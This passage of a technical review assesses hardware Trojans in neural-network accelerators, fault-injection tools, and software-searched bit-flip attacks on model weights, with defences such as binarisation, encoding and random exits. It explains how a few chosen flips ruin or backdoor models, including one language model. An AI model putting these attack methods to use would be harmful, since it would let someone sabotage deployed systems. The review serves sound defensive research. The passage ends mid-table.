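The percentages in the overhead column depend on the size of the host accelerator as well as the Trojan, so they are a poor guide to which Trojan is easiest to find. HAMLOCK's three-neuron circuit adds 0.0237 mW to every host, which is 3.39% of the power of the VGG-16 accelerator (0.70 mW) but only 0.01% for the ResNet-18 accelerator (186.70 mW). FINN-Tro's 6.71% overhead amounts to 922 lookup tables and looks large mainly because the host has only 13,743. A fair comparison would need absolute figures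 or, preferably, measurements of the different Trojans in the same host.

Warnecke and colleagues, Grimsholm and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues ran their infected accelerators on FPGA boards, whereas HAMLOCK's area and power figures are estimates from synthesis for a 45 nm process. These estimates are adequate for judging size, but they do not include the measurement noise or variation between chips that the HAMLOCK team's argument about side channels depends on.

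The table leaves out several kinds of accelerator. Ahmed and colleagues mention recent Trojans in accelerators for transformers (the networks behind language models) and spiking networks (which compute with brief pulses). Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that he expects its method of monitoring neurons to work for language models too, although the payload may need to change. His team is working on this, but the published results cover only image classifiers.

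### Spare circuits that check the others

Few teams have tested a hardware defence on an infected accelerator. One detailed example is *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, by Sun, Halak and Kazmierski at the University of Southampton. The team designed accelerators for three compact image classifiers and placed a Trojan in one processing element at a time to find where it did the most harm. They ran most of the experiments in a MATLAB emulation, after checking it against RTL simulations.

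The accelerators misclassified 4% to 9% of traffic signs when no Trojan was active. A Trojan in the final element, which picks the largest logit, raised the misclassification rate to 100%. The rate was 68% to 91% with a Trojan in an activation layer, and 8% to 35% with one in a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value from each small region. Trojans in the convolutional and fully connected layers had little effect.

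Sun and colleagues then protected the vulnerable elements in two ways. The first defence makes three copies of each element and takes a majority vote, which adds 6% to 10% to the accelerator's area. The second adds two spare elements that repeat the work of one active element at a time. If the results disagree, the controller switches to a backup. This defence uses only 128 logic modules, or 0.2% to 0.4% of the area. However, a full round of checks takes up to 148 clock cycles, and a Trojan can corrupt results until its element is checked.

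Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert one Trojan and knows about the defence. In an unprotected accelerator, this attacker targets the final element, and 100% of images are misclassified. In the protected accelerators, the attacker instead targets a less important pooling element, which the first defence doesn't cover. The misclassification rate is then 9% to 14% with the first defence and 5% to 14% with the second. An unprotected accelerator with a Trojan in that same pooling element misclassifies 8% to 12% of images, almost the same as with the first defence.

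This is a sensible way to estimate the most damage one well-placed Trojan can do, and it is better than testing only against an attacker who ignores the defence. But the results don't measure how well the vote corrects a Trojan in the final element. They also depend on the team having identified every vulnerable place.

That list of vulnerable places is doubtful because the payload changed along with the location. In the convolutional and fully connected layers, the Trojan only made a multiplier less precise. In the final element, it picked the smallest logit instead of the largest, which did more damage, as expected. FINN-Tro reduces CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10% by altering the output of a fully connected layer, a type that Sun and colleagues rate as robust.

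Both defences would probably miss several of the other Trojans in the table. Comparing extra copies of an element checks its calculation but not its inputs. If a Trojan has replaced the weights, as in Warnecke and colleagues' attack, every copy receives the same wrong weights and they all agree. The copies would also agree if HAMLOCK or FINN-Tro changed the logits before they reached the final element. This is a prediction from the designs, since Sun and colleagues tested only Trojans based on one from their own 2022 paper.

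They do acknowledge that neither defence helps much against a Trojan that leaks information without causing errors, and that an attacker who can alter several elements would force the defender to add more copies.

### Power traces and performance counters

Baltagi and colleagues (2026) apply machine learning to detecting Trojans from power traces in *ML-Based Hardware Trojan Detection in AI Accelerators via Power Side-Channel Analysis*, which Ahmed and colleagues cite. A power trace records consumption over time, so it can contain evidence that an average hides. For instance, a Trojan that acts on every fifth image might leave a pattern that repeats every five images.

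The FINN-Tro results show how a detector trained on power measurements could learn differences that the Trojan didn't cause. Ahmed and colleagues reported one power figure for each version of their accelerators. Ten of the 12 infected versions had a lower figure than the clean version of the same accelerator, although all 12 contained extra logic. The largest difference was 11 mW, on an accelerator that draws about 2 W. Small differences in how the design tools placed the circuit probably outweighed the power the Trojan used.

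A detector trained on one clean build and several infected ones could score well by recognising the individual builds rather than detecting the Trojan. To rule this out, a tester would have to build the clean accelerator several times and check that the detector accepts clean builds it was not trained on. Boards and individual manufactured chips also vary, so the tester would need to repeat the check on boards and chips that were not used in training.

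Rahaman and colleagues favour performance counters, which are cheaper to use because they need no measuring equipment. Their paper is a survey, so it is more useful for the idea than as evidence that counters would catch a particular Trojan. Bhunia told Help Net Security that monitoring a model's internal behaviour, combined with checks on the finished silicon, could be very effective against attacks like HAMLOCK.

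Results would depend on what the counters record. Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan adds no clock cycles, and FINN-Tro slows the CIFAR-10 accelerator by at most 1.5%, so timing alone would reveal little. A count of predictions per class would soon expose the version of FINN-Tro that always outputs "class 3", but would be much less likely to expose a backdoor that acts only on the rare image with a patch.

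### Attacks and defences that have not met

Warnecke and colleagues, Amgain and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues each built a Trojan and argued that it would be hard to detect, but none of them ran another group's hardware detector on it. Sun and colleagues tested their defences only on their own family of Trojans. Testing one's own Trojan is a reasonable first step, since there is no shared set of infected accelerators to use. But these results don't show which defence is better, or whether a defence works on a Trojan that its designers did not anticipate.

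A working demonstration proves that an attack is feasible for someone with the stated access. This is especially useful to know when the host is a commercial product, as in Warnecke and colleagues' experiment. A demonstration does not show how often anyone attempts such an attack. Amgain and colleagues note that incidents involving deep learning accelerators have not been widely reported, which could mean that attacks are rare or that nobody has noticed them.

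Demonstrating a Trojan does not show that an untested defence would fail against it. An overhead below 1% suggests that a Trojan will be hard to detect, but the right experiment might still find it easily. HAMLOCK is a good place to start testing because its code is public and the main claim about its hardware is still untested.

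## Random faults injected in simulation and emulation

Hardware Trojan researchers have no shared set of infected accelerators, but engineers who study accidental faults have had common tools for years. They use fault injection, which means they deliberately corrupt a bit or signal, run a neural network, and check whether its output changes. The tools differ mainly in how much of the hardware they model, and for some networks this difference changes the measured failure rate tenfold.

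### The steps of a campaign

A fault-injection campaign repeats one short experiment thousands or millions of times:

1. The tester chooses a fault model. The usual ones are a bit flip, which inverts a bit once, and a stuck-at fault, which holds a bit or wire at 0 or 1 permanently.
2. The network processes a set of inputs without any fault, and the tester keeps the outputs as a reference.
3. The tool picks a fault site at random. For a stored weight, this means a layer, a weight and a bit position. For a brief fault inside the circuit, it also means a clock cycle.
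4. The tool injects the fault and runs inference again.
5. The tester compares the result with the reference and classifies the outcome.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of faults into four classes. The outcome is benign if the output stays the same, a hang if the program takes more than twice its normal time, a detected error if the hardware raises an alarm, and silent data corruption if the output is wrong without any warning.

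Many testers of classifiers count only changed predictions, though not all in the same way. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) records a failure whenever the predicted class differs from the fault-free one, while *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues) checks whether the prediction is correct. The two rules give different results on images that the network already gets wrong, because a change from one wrong class to another is a failure only under the first.

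The fault model also affects the score. Every stored bit is already 0 or 1, so one of its two possible stuck-at faults changes nothing. Stuck-at faults in weights therefore cause failures half as often as flips of the same bits, although the network is no more robust.

A tool that picks layers with equal probability will test each weight in a small layer far more often than each weight in a large one. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the first layer has 432 weights and some later layers have 36,864. The software described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) can prevent this by picking layers in proportion to their size. It also generates all the faults before the run starts, so a tester could apply the same list with and without a defence.

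### Software, simulators and circuits

| Where the tester injects | Faults it can represent | What it leaves out | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software model of the network | Changes to weights and intermediate results | Registers, control signals and the layout of the calculation on the chip | Close to normal inference |
| Architectural simulator | Changes to a processor's registers, caches and memory | Individual gates and wires | Slower than software, faster than RTL |
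| RTL simulation | Changes to any register or signal in a chosen clock cycle | Physical defects below the register level | 76 minutes for one layer on a full chip with an 8 by 8 array |
| FPGA | Changes to signals that have injection circuitry | All other signals | 4.59 ms per inference for a small ResNet-18 |

Software injection is the easiest method because it needs no hardware design. Ares, TensorFI, PyTorchFI and MRFI all work this way, and none of them represents a particular accelerator. The method models a flipped bit in a stored weight well, because every later calculation uses the altered number. It is less suited to faults in the circuit, where one bad register can corrupt many results at once, and it can't show a control fault that hangs the chip.

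*CHAOS* (Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues, 2026) added fault injection to gem5, a widely used processor simulator, and tested eight ordinary programs on a simulated RISC-V processor. Faults in the instruction cache nearly always caused a crash, while faults in main memory usually had no effect or silently corrupted data. The reported rates need some caution because the paper first states that no run timed out, then reports timeouts in up to 13% of runs for one program. CHAOS does not model an AI accelerator, but it could help test the processor that controls one.

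Large language models are too big for most simulators, so *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults on real GPUs, by flipping bits in an instruction's input register and restoring them afterwards. The paper rejected RTL simulation because it is too slow, and software injection because the resulting errors don't spread realistically. Its injection rates were higher than those reported for real training systems, so the experiments are stress tests and don't estimate how often training goes wrong.

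Researchers have spent much of the past decade trying to make RTL injection practical. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) adds an injection unit to a small digit classifier written in RTL to inject both stuck-at faults and brief bit flips. *FIdelity* (2020) imitates the effects of faults in NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, without running the RTL, but replaces some faulty values with random ones. *Thales* (2022) estimates failure rates by analysis and checks them with RTL injection on a TPU-like array of 32 by 32 units.

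Two tools from 2023 combine RTL with software. SiFI-AI uses the open accelerator Gemmini and simulates in RTL only the part of the work that a fault can reach. *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* similarly simulates one channel of a convolutional layer in RTL and finishes the inference in software. In 2024, *SAFFIRA* replaced RTL with equations for a generic systolic array, a grid of processing elements that pass data to their neighbours at each clock cycle. Its developers claim it is more than 2,000 times as fast as RTL injection, but the equations omit faults in control signals and in the connections between elements.

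### ENFOR-SA simulates one tile in RTL

Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, came close to the speed of software injection while keeping the array in RTL. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, runs the network until it reaches the layer under test. The tool then sends only the tile (a small block of the calculation) that the fault will affect to an RTL simulation of the array, which also comes from Gemmini. It injects the fault there and returns the faulty result to PyTorch, which completes the inference.

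ENFOR-SA's injection method relies on how Verilator, the open-source simulator that translates the RTL into C++, updates registers. In a systolic array, each register copies its value from a neighbour. ENFOR-SA corrupts the neighbour's value just before the copy, so the target register receives the error. The neighbour then receives its own correct value in the same step. An earlier open tool, HDFIT, accepts arbitrary designs but adds code to every assignment, and an 8 by 8 array has 632 assignments.

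Across ten quantised image classifiers, an ENFOR-SA campaign took 6% longer on average than software injection, and 14.7% longer in the worst case. In a separate test, Tonetto and colleagues simulated the first layer of ResNet-50 on arrays of five sizes and reported that ENFOR-SA was 569 times faster than full-chip RTL simulation. With an 8 by 8 array, simulating the full chip took 1 hour 16 minutes, while simulating the isolated array took 5.86 seconds.

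In an accuracy check, ENFOR-SA and HDFIT produced identical faulty outputs when given the same random matrices, fault sites and clock cycles. This is good evidence that the injection shortcut is exact. But both tools simulated only the array, so the test doesn't compare faulty outputs with those of a full chip. ENFOR-SA leaves out Gemmini's on-chip memory and the logic that loads data into the array, so it could not, for instance, represent a fault in the kind of data-loading circuitry where Warnecke and colleagues placed their Trojan.

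The experiments also revealed a large gap between RTL and software results. The team injected nearly 42 million faults and counted how often the predicted class changed:

| Network | Software injection | ENFOR-SA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
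| Mean of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

(The paper's text gives the last ratio as 5.3.) The hardware masks many faults before they reach the software, for example when a corrupted weight is multiplied by an input of zero. No single correction factor would fix the software results, because they also rank the networks differently from the RTL results. DeiT-T looks almost four times as fragile as MobileNetV2 in software, but slightly more robust in RTL.

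These results apply to brief faults in the array's registers. Bit flips in stored weights persist, so the lower RTL rates would be misleading for parameter faults in memory.

RTL injection can also show which parts of the array most need protection. One of Gemmini's control signals makes a processing element pass its running total to the element below. If a fault switches the signal on at the wrong time, the error spreads down the rest of the column, so faults near the top do more damage. Software injection has no equivalent of this signal. Tonetto and colleagues measured speed on arrays of up to 64 by 64, but took their failure rates from an 8 by 8 array, which is much smaller than the first TPU's 256 by 256 array.

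### An accelerator on an FPGA

A tester can build a circuit on an FPGA, instead of simulating it, and inject faults while it runs. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) distinguishes tools that inject faults by reconfiguring the FPGA from those that do so by adding small circuits to the design. Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025), in *FPGA-Based Emulation and Fault Injection for CNN Inference Accelerators*, took the second approach with a version of NVDLA with 64 multipliers. Their open-source emulator can replace the output of any multiplier with zero or another constant.

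The emulator runs a small 8-bit ResNet-18 at 217 inferences per second on CIFAR-10 images, the same speed as without the fault circuitry. The most flexible version of that circuitry adds about 1.7% to the number of lookup tables in the accelerator. In 210 injections, accuracy fell as the number of faulty multipliers rose. When multipliers were disturbed one at a time, some were more sensitive than others, but their positions showed no clear pattern, unlike in Gemmini, where there were row and column effects.

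Masar and colleagues compare their emulator's 217 inferences per second with SAFFIRA's 5.8 simulations per second, which would make the emulator 37 times faster. On workload alone, this ratio understates the emulator's advantage, because the emulator runs all of ResNet-18 while SAFFIRA's figure covers only two convolutional layers. But SAFFIRA models how an error moves through a systolic array, whereas the emulator only overrides multiplier outputs in a different accelerator.

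In the paper's own measurements, a desktop processor using four threads ran the same 8-bit network in 5.67 ms, or 176 inferences per second. Ordinary software injection on that computer might therefore be nearly as fast as the FPGA. The emulator's main benefit is that the faults occur in a real accelerator design, though for now only in the multipliers.

FPGA tools are also hard to adapt. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that they depend on particular prototypes, which are difficult to enlarge or modify. FPGAs also don't reproduce the physical behaviour of a manufactured chip. Tests on packaged chips capture that behaviour but bring other complications, such as the temperature and day-to-day variation mentioned in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026).

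### Errors produced by faulty gates

Software tools often model a fault as a single bit flip, with every bit equally likely to flip. Tung and colleagues tested this assumption at NVIDIA by simulating stuck-at faults in the gates of a data-centre GPU. They used 63 small programs, including matrix multiplications, and more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption.

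Just over half of the corrupted values had become zero, often because a control fault had prevented a calculation. Only 1.01% were infinities or "not a number" codes, so a defence that checks only for those would miss almost all the errors. The remaining 48.31% were other wrong values. Fewer than 40% of these had a single flipped bit, and the high bits flipped less often than the low ones. The errors also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory.

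A uniform single-bit test is therefore unrealistic for permanent faults in a GPU's logic. It gives too much weight to the high bits, which do the most damage, but it also misses errors that affect many values at once. Tung and colleagues propose that software tools draw their errors from the measured patterns instead. This would keep most of the tools' speed, though the patterns come from one GPU design and may not suit NVDLA or Gemmini. The patterns also don't cover flips in stored weights, because the simulated GPU's memory had error correction and the team injected faults only into the GPU's logic.

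### How many injections are enough

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. Ruospo and colleagues did so for the weights of two small networks, which took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2. Most teams take a random sample instead. The usual formula for its size comes from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper by Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{e^2\,(N-1)}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

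Here $n$ is the number of faults to inject, $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error, and $t$ depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The expected share of faults that cause a failure is $p$. Testers who don't know $p$ use 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

Consider a network with 11.2 million 8-bit weights, about the size of ResNet-18. It has 89.6 million weight bits. For a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence,

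$$n = \frac{89{,}600{,}000}{1 + \dfrac{0.01^2 \times 89{,}599{,}999}{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 9{,}603$$

A network ten times larger would need only one more injection, but the running time also depends on the number of test images. Running 10,000 images for each of the 9,603 faults requires 96 million inferences, which takes about five days at 217 inferences per second.

All ten networks in the ENFOR-SA experiment had RTL failure rates of 1% or less, so a margin of error of 1 percentage point could hide every difference between them. The margin shrinks when the true rate is far from 50%. With 9,603 injections and a true rate of 0.5%, it is about 0.14 points, which is still more than a quarter of the rate.

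The formula also gives a sample size for the network as a whole, not for each of its parts. For ResNet-20, with a 1-point margin of error and 99% confidence, Ruospo and colleagues needed 16,625 of the 17.2 million possible stuck-at faults, but only 27 of them fell in the first layer. Estimating each layer's failure rate from this sample gave an average error of 1.57 points. Sampling each layer separately took 307,650 injections and reduced the average error to 0.19 points.

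To compare bit positions as well, the team had to sample every position in every layer, which took 4.9 million injections. They cut this to 207,837 by assuming that bits whose flips barely change a weight rarely cause failures. The average error was 0.08 points. The assumption worked for both networks the team checked against a full campaign.

TreeFI also takes the stored value into account. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.37 enormous but turns 3.7 into almost zero. Bires and colleagues group values that respond similarly to a flip, then run more injections on groups that are common or hard to predict. For faults in the intermediate results of ResNet8, a very small classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier sampling method. A full campaign of 9.4 million injections confirmed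 that TreeFI's error was within the 1-point target.

The largest saving, a factor of 72.1, was for a transformer too large for a full check. Bires and colleagues tested only 32-bit floating-point numbers but expect the method to extend to quantised integers. The saving may be smaller for these, because flipping a given bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by the same amount whatever its value.

### Ten bits among 89.6 million

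Suppose that only ten of the 89.6 million bits in the earlier example are catastrophic, meaning that flipping any one of them ruins the network. The expected number in the sample is

$$9{,}603 \times \frac{10}{89{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

Only about one campaign in a thousand would include any of the ten bits. The others would accurately estimate the average failure rate, since ten bits hardly affect it, and the network would look safe.

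A campaign can produce no failures even when many bits are dangerous. If 9,603 flips are all harmless, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.03% of all flips cause a failure, which could still mean 28,000 bits. A tester would need about 6 million random injections to have an even chance of hitting one of the ten catastrophic bits.

The average effect of randomly injected faults is the right measure for accidental faults, provided that the fault model matches the hardware. But an attacker may be able to search for the most damaging bits, so a good result in a random campaign is almost no evidence that a network or its defence can withstand a bit-flip attack.

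## Bit-flip attacks searched for in software

Researchers study deliberate attacks by using a program to search for the few bit flips that do the most damage, applying them to a copy of the model and measuring the effect. These simulations do not test an attack on physical memory. The result is a number of flips, a loss of accuracy or an attack success rate, and it applies only to the model and search method used.

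### Thirteen bits out of 93.5 million

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, posed the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\hat{B}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\hat{B}),t\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;B),t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\hat{B},B)\le N_b$$

$B$ is the stored bits of the weights, and $\hat{B}$ is those bits after the attack. $f$ is the network's output for a batch of images $x$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from a target $t$. $D$ is the number of bits that differ between $B$ and $\hat{B}$, and $N_b$ is the maximum number the attacker may flip. The targets are the intact network's outputs, so the attacker needs the weights and a few images but no labels or training data.

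The search adds one bit flip at a time, using gradients to estimate how strongly each bit affects the loss. Trying every combination is infeasible, because there are nearly 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from the 93.5 million in an 8-bit ResNet-18. On ImageNet, 13 flips found by the search lowered the network's accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. In the same network, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

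The search picks flips one by one, so 13 is an upper limit on the number of flips an attacker needs, and a better search might find a smaller set. If a defence raises the count, the model may be sturdier, or the defence may only have made this search less effective.

The number of flips needed also varies from run to run, depending on which images the search uses. Five runs on an 8-bit ResNet-32 took 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips. Storing weights in 6 or 4 bits made no consistent difference, and training the network to cope with a flipped bit didn't help either.

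### Ruining a model or steering it

An untargeted attack like this one ruins the model's overall accuracy, which its owner would probably notice. A targeted attack is designed to change chosen predictions and leave the rest unchanged. The attacker might want one class mistaken for another, a single image misclassified, or a backdoor activated by a trigger patch.

The number of bit flips an attack needs depends on its goal. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-20 that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Successful attacks needed an average of 19 flips to ruin accuracy, 22 to make the network assign 1,000 assorted images to one class, and 6 to misclassify one image. The goals also depend on different bits, so a defence that works against one can fail against another.

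### Flips chosen without data

The attacker in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) can change stored weights but has no images and can't run the model. The method uses the stored values and the network's structure to choose weights, then flips their sign bits. A second version adds one pass through the network with random input.

With that one pass, a single flip removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. The 2019 search needed five flips for a similar result in the same comparison. One flip also cut the score of Mask R-CNN, which finds objects in images, from 0.38 to 0.01. Two flips took the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 0% on 50 mathematics questions, and it produced repetitive text instead of answers. The model still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips.

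Some of the paper's figures conflict. For the version that never runs the model, one table lists a 99.7% accuracy loss for ResNet-50 after eight flips, but another lists 41% after eight and 52% after ten. The paper also presents nearly the same comparison of attacks twice, once for 8-bit models and once for full precision. The format matters because flipping the sign bit of a floating-point 0.37 gives −0.37, whereas flipping the highest bit of the 8-bit integer in the earlier example gives −0.91. The general finding is still convincing, since many of the 48 image classifiers tested collapsed within ten flips.

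For floating-point models, an attacker may not need to search for which bits to flip. One random bit flip in the exponent left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6% accuracy. Rakin and colleagues had seen the same weakness in a floating-point ResNet-18, so they concentrated on quantised models.

Galil and colleagues also considered three existing defences: weight scaling, binarised networks and encoding. Weight scaling, the simplest, stores each weight multiplied by a constant and divides by that constant during inference. This shrinks an error added to the stored number but has no effect on a sign flip, because $-c\theta/c$ is still $-\theta$.

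### Binarised networks

In a binarised network, each weight is either −1 or +1. A flip can still reverse a weight, but it can't make it much larger. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, also reduced most of the signals between layers to one bit, then widened the layers to recover some of the lost accuracy. They tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet with the 2019 search:

| Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips |
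|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 69.1% | 0.11% | 13 |
| Plain binary network | 51.9% | 4.33% | 5,000 |
| RA-BNN | 60.9% | 37.1% | 5,000 |

This was a large improvement by the standards of 2021, though it lowered accuracy by eight points before any attack. The paper calls the result a complete defence, which is an overstatement because the model lost another 24 points under attack.

RA-BNN's advantage over a plain binary network also depended on the attacker's goal. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, ruining accuracy took 2,519 flips for RA-BNN and 1,080 for the plain version. Sending every image to one chosen class took 226 flips for RA-BNN and 529 for the plain version.

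Later tests were less favourable to RA-BNN. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran three targeted attacks with 50 flips each. An attack on single images had an average success rate of 99% against RA-BNN, compared with 81% against undefended models. They conclude that binarisation makes models more vulnerable to targeted attacks. The single-image results fit that conclusion, but TBT, one of the backdoor attacks, did better against RA-BNN than against undefended models in only three of eight cases.

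In 2025, Galil and colleagues attacked a binarised ResNet-18 built with the RA-BNN recipe, a defence that had previously withstood thousands of bit flips. The network lost 61% of its accuracy after three flips and 96.5% after ten. The paper doesn't specify which data the network used or where the flips landed. The attack ranks weights mainly by size, but the weights in a binary network are all the same size, so it may have flipped scale factors or other numbers kept at higher precision, or the unrounded weights that exist only during training. An attack on scale factors would expose a real weakness that the 2021 test missed, but an attack on the unrounded weights wouldn't work on a deployed model, which doesn't contain them.

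### Codes and checksums

DeepNcode stores each 8-bit weight as a pattern of 12 to 14 bits and each 4-bit weight as a pattern of 7 to 9, which increases the memory needed by 50% to 125%. Only some of the possible patterns are valid, and any two valid patterns differ in at least three or four bits, depending on the code, so a single flip produces an invalid pattern. Velčický and colleagues assigned the patterns so that two values that differ only in the highest bit, the one attackers flip most often, have patterns that differ in especially many bits.

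The attacks were searched for on the unprotected model, not the protected one. The number of flips needed to make the same weight changes in the new 7-bit code was then calculated. In the paper's example, an attack changes two weights from −1 to 7 and one from −2 to 6, which takes three flips in ordinary 4-bit storage and 21 in the 7-bit code.

An attacker who knows the code can choose changes that need fewer flips. According to the paper's table of distances, changing −1 to 6 or −2 to 7 takes only three flips. The attacker could therefore reach almost the same weights with nine flips instead of 21. The code guarantees a factor of three, and the paper's figure of about seven is based on an attacker who ignores the defence.

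The factor falls again if the decoder repairs invalid patterns by choosing the nearest valid one. With this code, two flips in the same weight can make such a decoder choose a wrong value. Galil and colleagues describe DeepNcode's decoder as working this way and argue, without measurements, that an attacker could change a weight to a valid pattern of the opposite sign. The defence can therefore be beaten, but the attacker would still need more flips than without it.

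Checksums and hashes are meant to reveal an attack. Velčický and colleagues report claimed detection rates of 96.1% on ResNet-18 for RADAR, which keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights, and 100% for HASHTAG, which uses hashes. They point out that an attacker could defeat RADAR by flipping one more bit, in the checksum, unless the checksums are in secure memory on the chip. Detection rates like these can't be compared with the number of flips an attack needs, because the harm also depends on whether the attack is caught in time. An undetected attack that needs 2,000 flips may do more lasting harm than a six-flip attack that a checksum catches early.

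### Random exits and dummy operations

Aegis adds small classifiers to a network's hidden layers. For each input, it randomly selects a few of them and takes the first answer that is confident enough. Bit flips in the last layer don't affect inputs classified at an earlier layer. Aegis also trains the classifiers on simulated bit-flip damage.

Wang and colleagues tested two network designs on four image datasets. They then repeated the attacks with an adaptive attacker who knows the whole defence except the random choices. Averaged over the eight combinations, the attack success rates with a limit of 50 flips were:

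| Attack | No defence | RA-BNN | Aegis | Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT (backdoor) | 80% | 52% | 17% | 41% |
| TA-LBF (one image) | 81% | 99% | 10% | 31% |
| ProFlip (backdoor) | 88% | 79% | 22% | 37% |

Aegis still helps against an attacker who knows about it, but the adaptive attacks succeeded about two to three times as often as the original attacks. The highest success rate was 60.8%, for the single-image attack on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10. Aegis reduced accuracy by less than two points and saved time, because many inputs left the network early. It also more than tripled the size of the small ResNet-32.

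A random defence is also weak against repeated attempts, which these averages don't measure. If each attempt succeeded independently 31% of the time, an attacker who could submit the same image five times would have an 84% chance of at least one success.

*ObfusBFA* (2025) inserts random dummy operations into inference so that carefully chosen flips behave more like random ones. Its tests include attackers who respond by flipping more bits. This is a reasonable test of persistence, but attackers can also adapt in other ways.

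### Protecting only the critical weights

If only a few weights are critical, protecting just those should add little overhead. Galil and colleagues used their own ranking to choose which weights to shield, then ran the 2019 search with up to ten flips. Shielding about 1% of the parameters cut the accuracy loss from 89% to zero for ResNet-18 and from 94% to 1.3% for ResNet-50. They say this nullified the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still had an accuracy loss of 44%.

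Shielding only 0.001% of the parameters, between 30 and 900 of them, cut ResNet-18's loss to 59% but did almost nothing for MobileNet-V2. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, shielding a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped, so the ranking does identify weights that matter.

The simulation assumes that the protection never fails. Real protection would need extra copies of the bits or an error-correcting code, and an attacker could target those too. The paper also doesn't specify whether the search was given the list of protected weights. An adaptive attack would look for the most damaging flips among the unprotected 99%.

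### Flips in the compiled program

All these defences except ObfusBFA protect the weights or limit the effect of changing them. But the machine code that runs the model, which a deep-learning compiler generates for a particular processor, is in memory too. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025) describes attacks that flip bits in this code and need only 1.4 flips on average.

An attack that flips bits in the instructions that process the weights leaves the weights themselves intact, so a checksum of the weights would still match and DeepNcode would decode every value correctly. Binarising the weights doesn't protect these instructions either. Velčický and colleagues assume that their decoding routine is safe because embedded devices usually keep programs in flash memory. But on an ordinary computer, programs run from DRAM, the same type of memory that holds the weights.

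### Why the published results can't be ranked

The experiments differ in nearly every setting that affects the score:

| Experiment | Models and data | Stored weights | Flip limit | What the attacker knows | Stopping rule or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search, Rakin and colleagues | AlexNet and ResNets; CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 4, 6 or 8 bits | None stated | Weights, gradients, sample images | Accuracy below 11% (CIFAR-10) or 0.2% (ImageNet) |
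| RA-BNN, Rakin and colleagues | ResNets and a small VGG; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 1 bit | 5,000 | Protected model, gradients, labelled images | Accuracy near guessing, or limit reached |
| Aegis, Wang and colleagues | ResNet-32, VGG-16; four image datasets | Quantised | 50, in some tests 500 | Model; in adaptive tests, also the defence | Attack success rate at the limit |
| DeepNcode, Velčický and colleagues | ResNets and VGG-11; CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 4 or 8 bits, encoded as 7 to 14 | None stated | Unprotected model | Accuracy near guessing; 99.99% success in one targeted protocol |
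| Selective protection, Galil and colleagues | ResNets, MobileNet-V2, a vision transformer; ImageNet | Unclear | 10 | Model; knowledge of the shield not stated | Accuracy lost within ten flips |

The number of bit flips needed to ruin an undefended network varies between experiments. In 2019, the original search took between 7 and 17 flips to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with a median of 10. The RA-BNN paper gives 20 flips in one table and 28 in another for the same kind of network, and the DeepNcode experiments averaged 19. The RA-BNN paper claims a 125-fold improvement by dividing 2,519 flips by 20. The improvement would be 252-fold with a baseline of 10 flips and 90-fold with a baseline of 28.

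Stopping rules can be just as misleading. The single flip that removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy left it at about 0.5%. The model is useless at that point, but the 2019 rule would require the attack to continue until accuracy fell below 0.2%.

The DeepNcode tests contain a more extreme case, on an 8-bit VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100. An attack that makes the model mistake one class for another stopped only at 99.99% success and took 150 flips on average. A stealthier version could also stop when its success rate hadn't changed for three rounds. It averaged 3.2 flips, but its average success rate was 0.5%, so the low count mostly reflects attacks that stopped without succeeding.

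Two defences can also swap places when only the measure changes. Suppose the same attack on a ten-class model gives these invented accuracies:

| Flips | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
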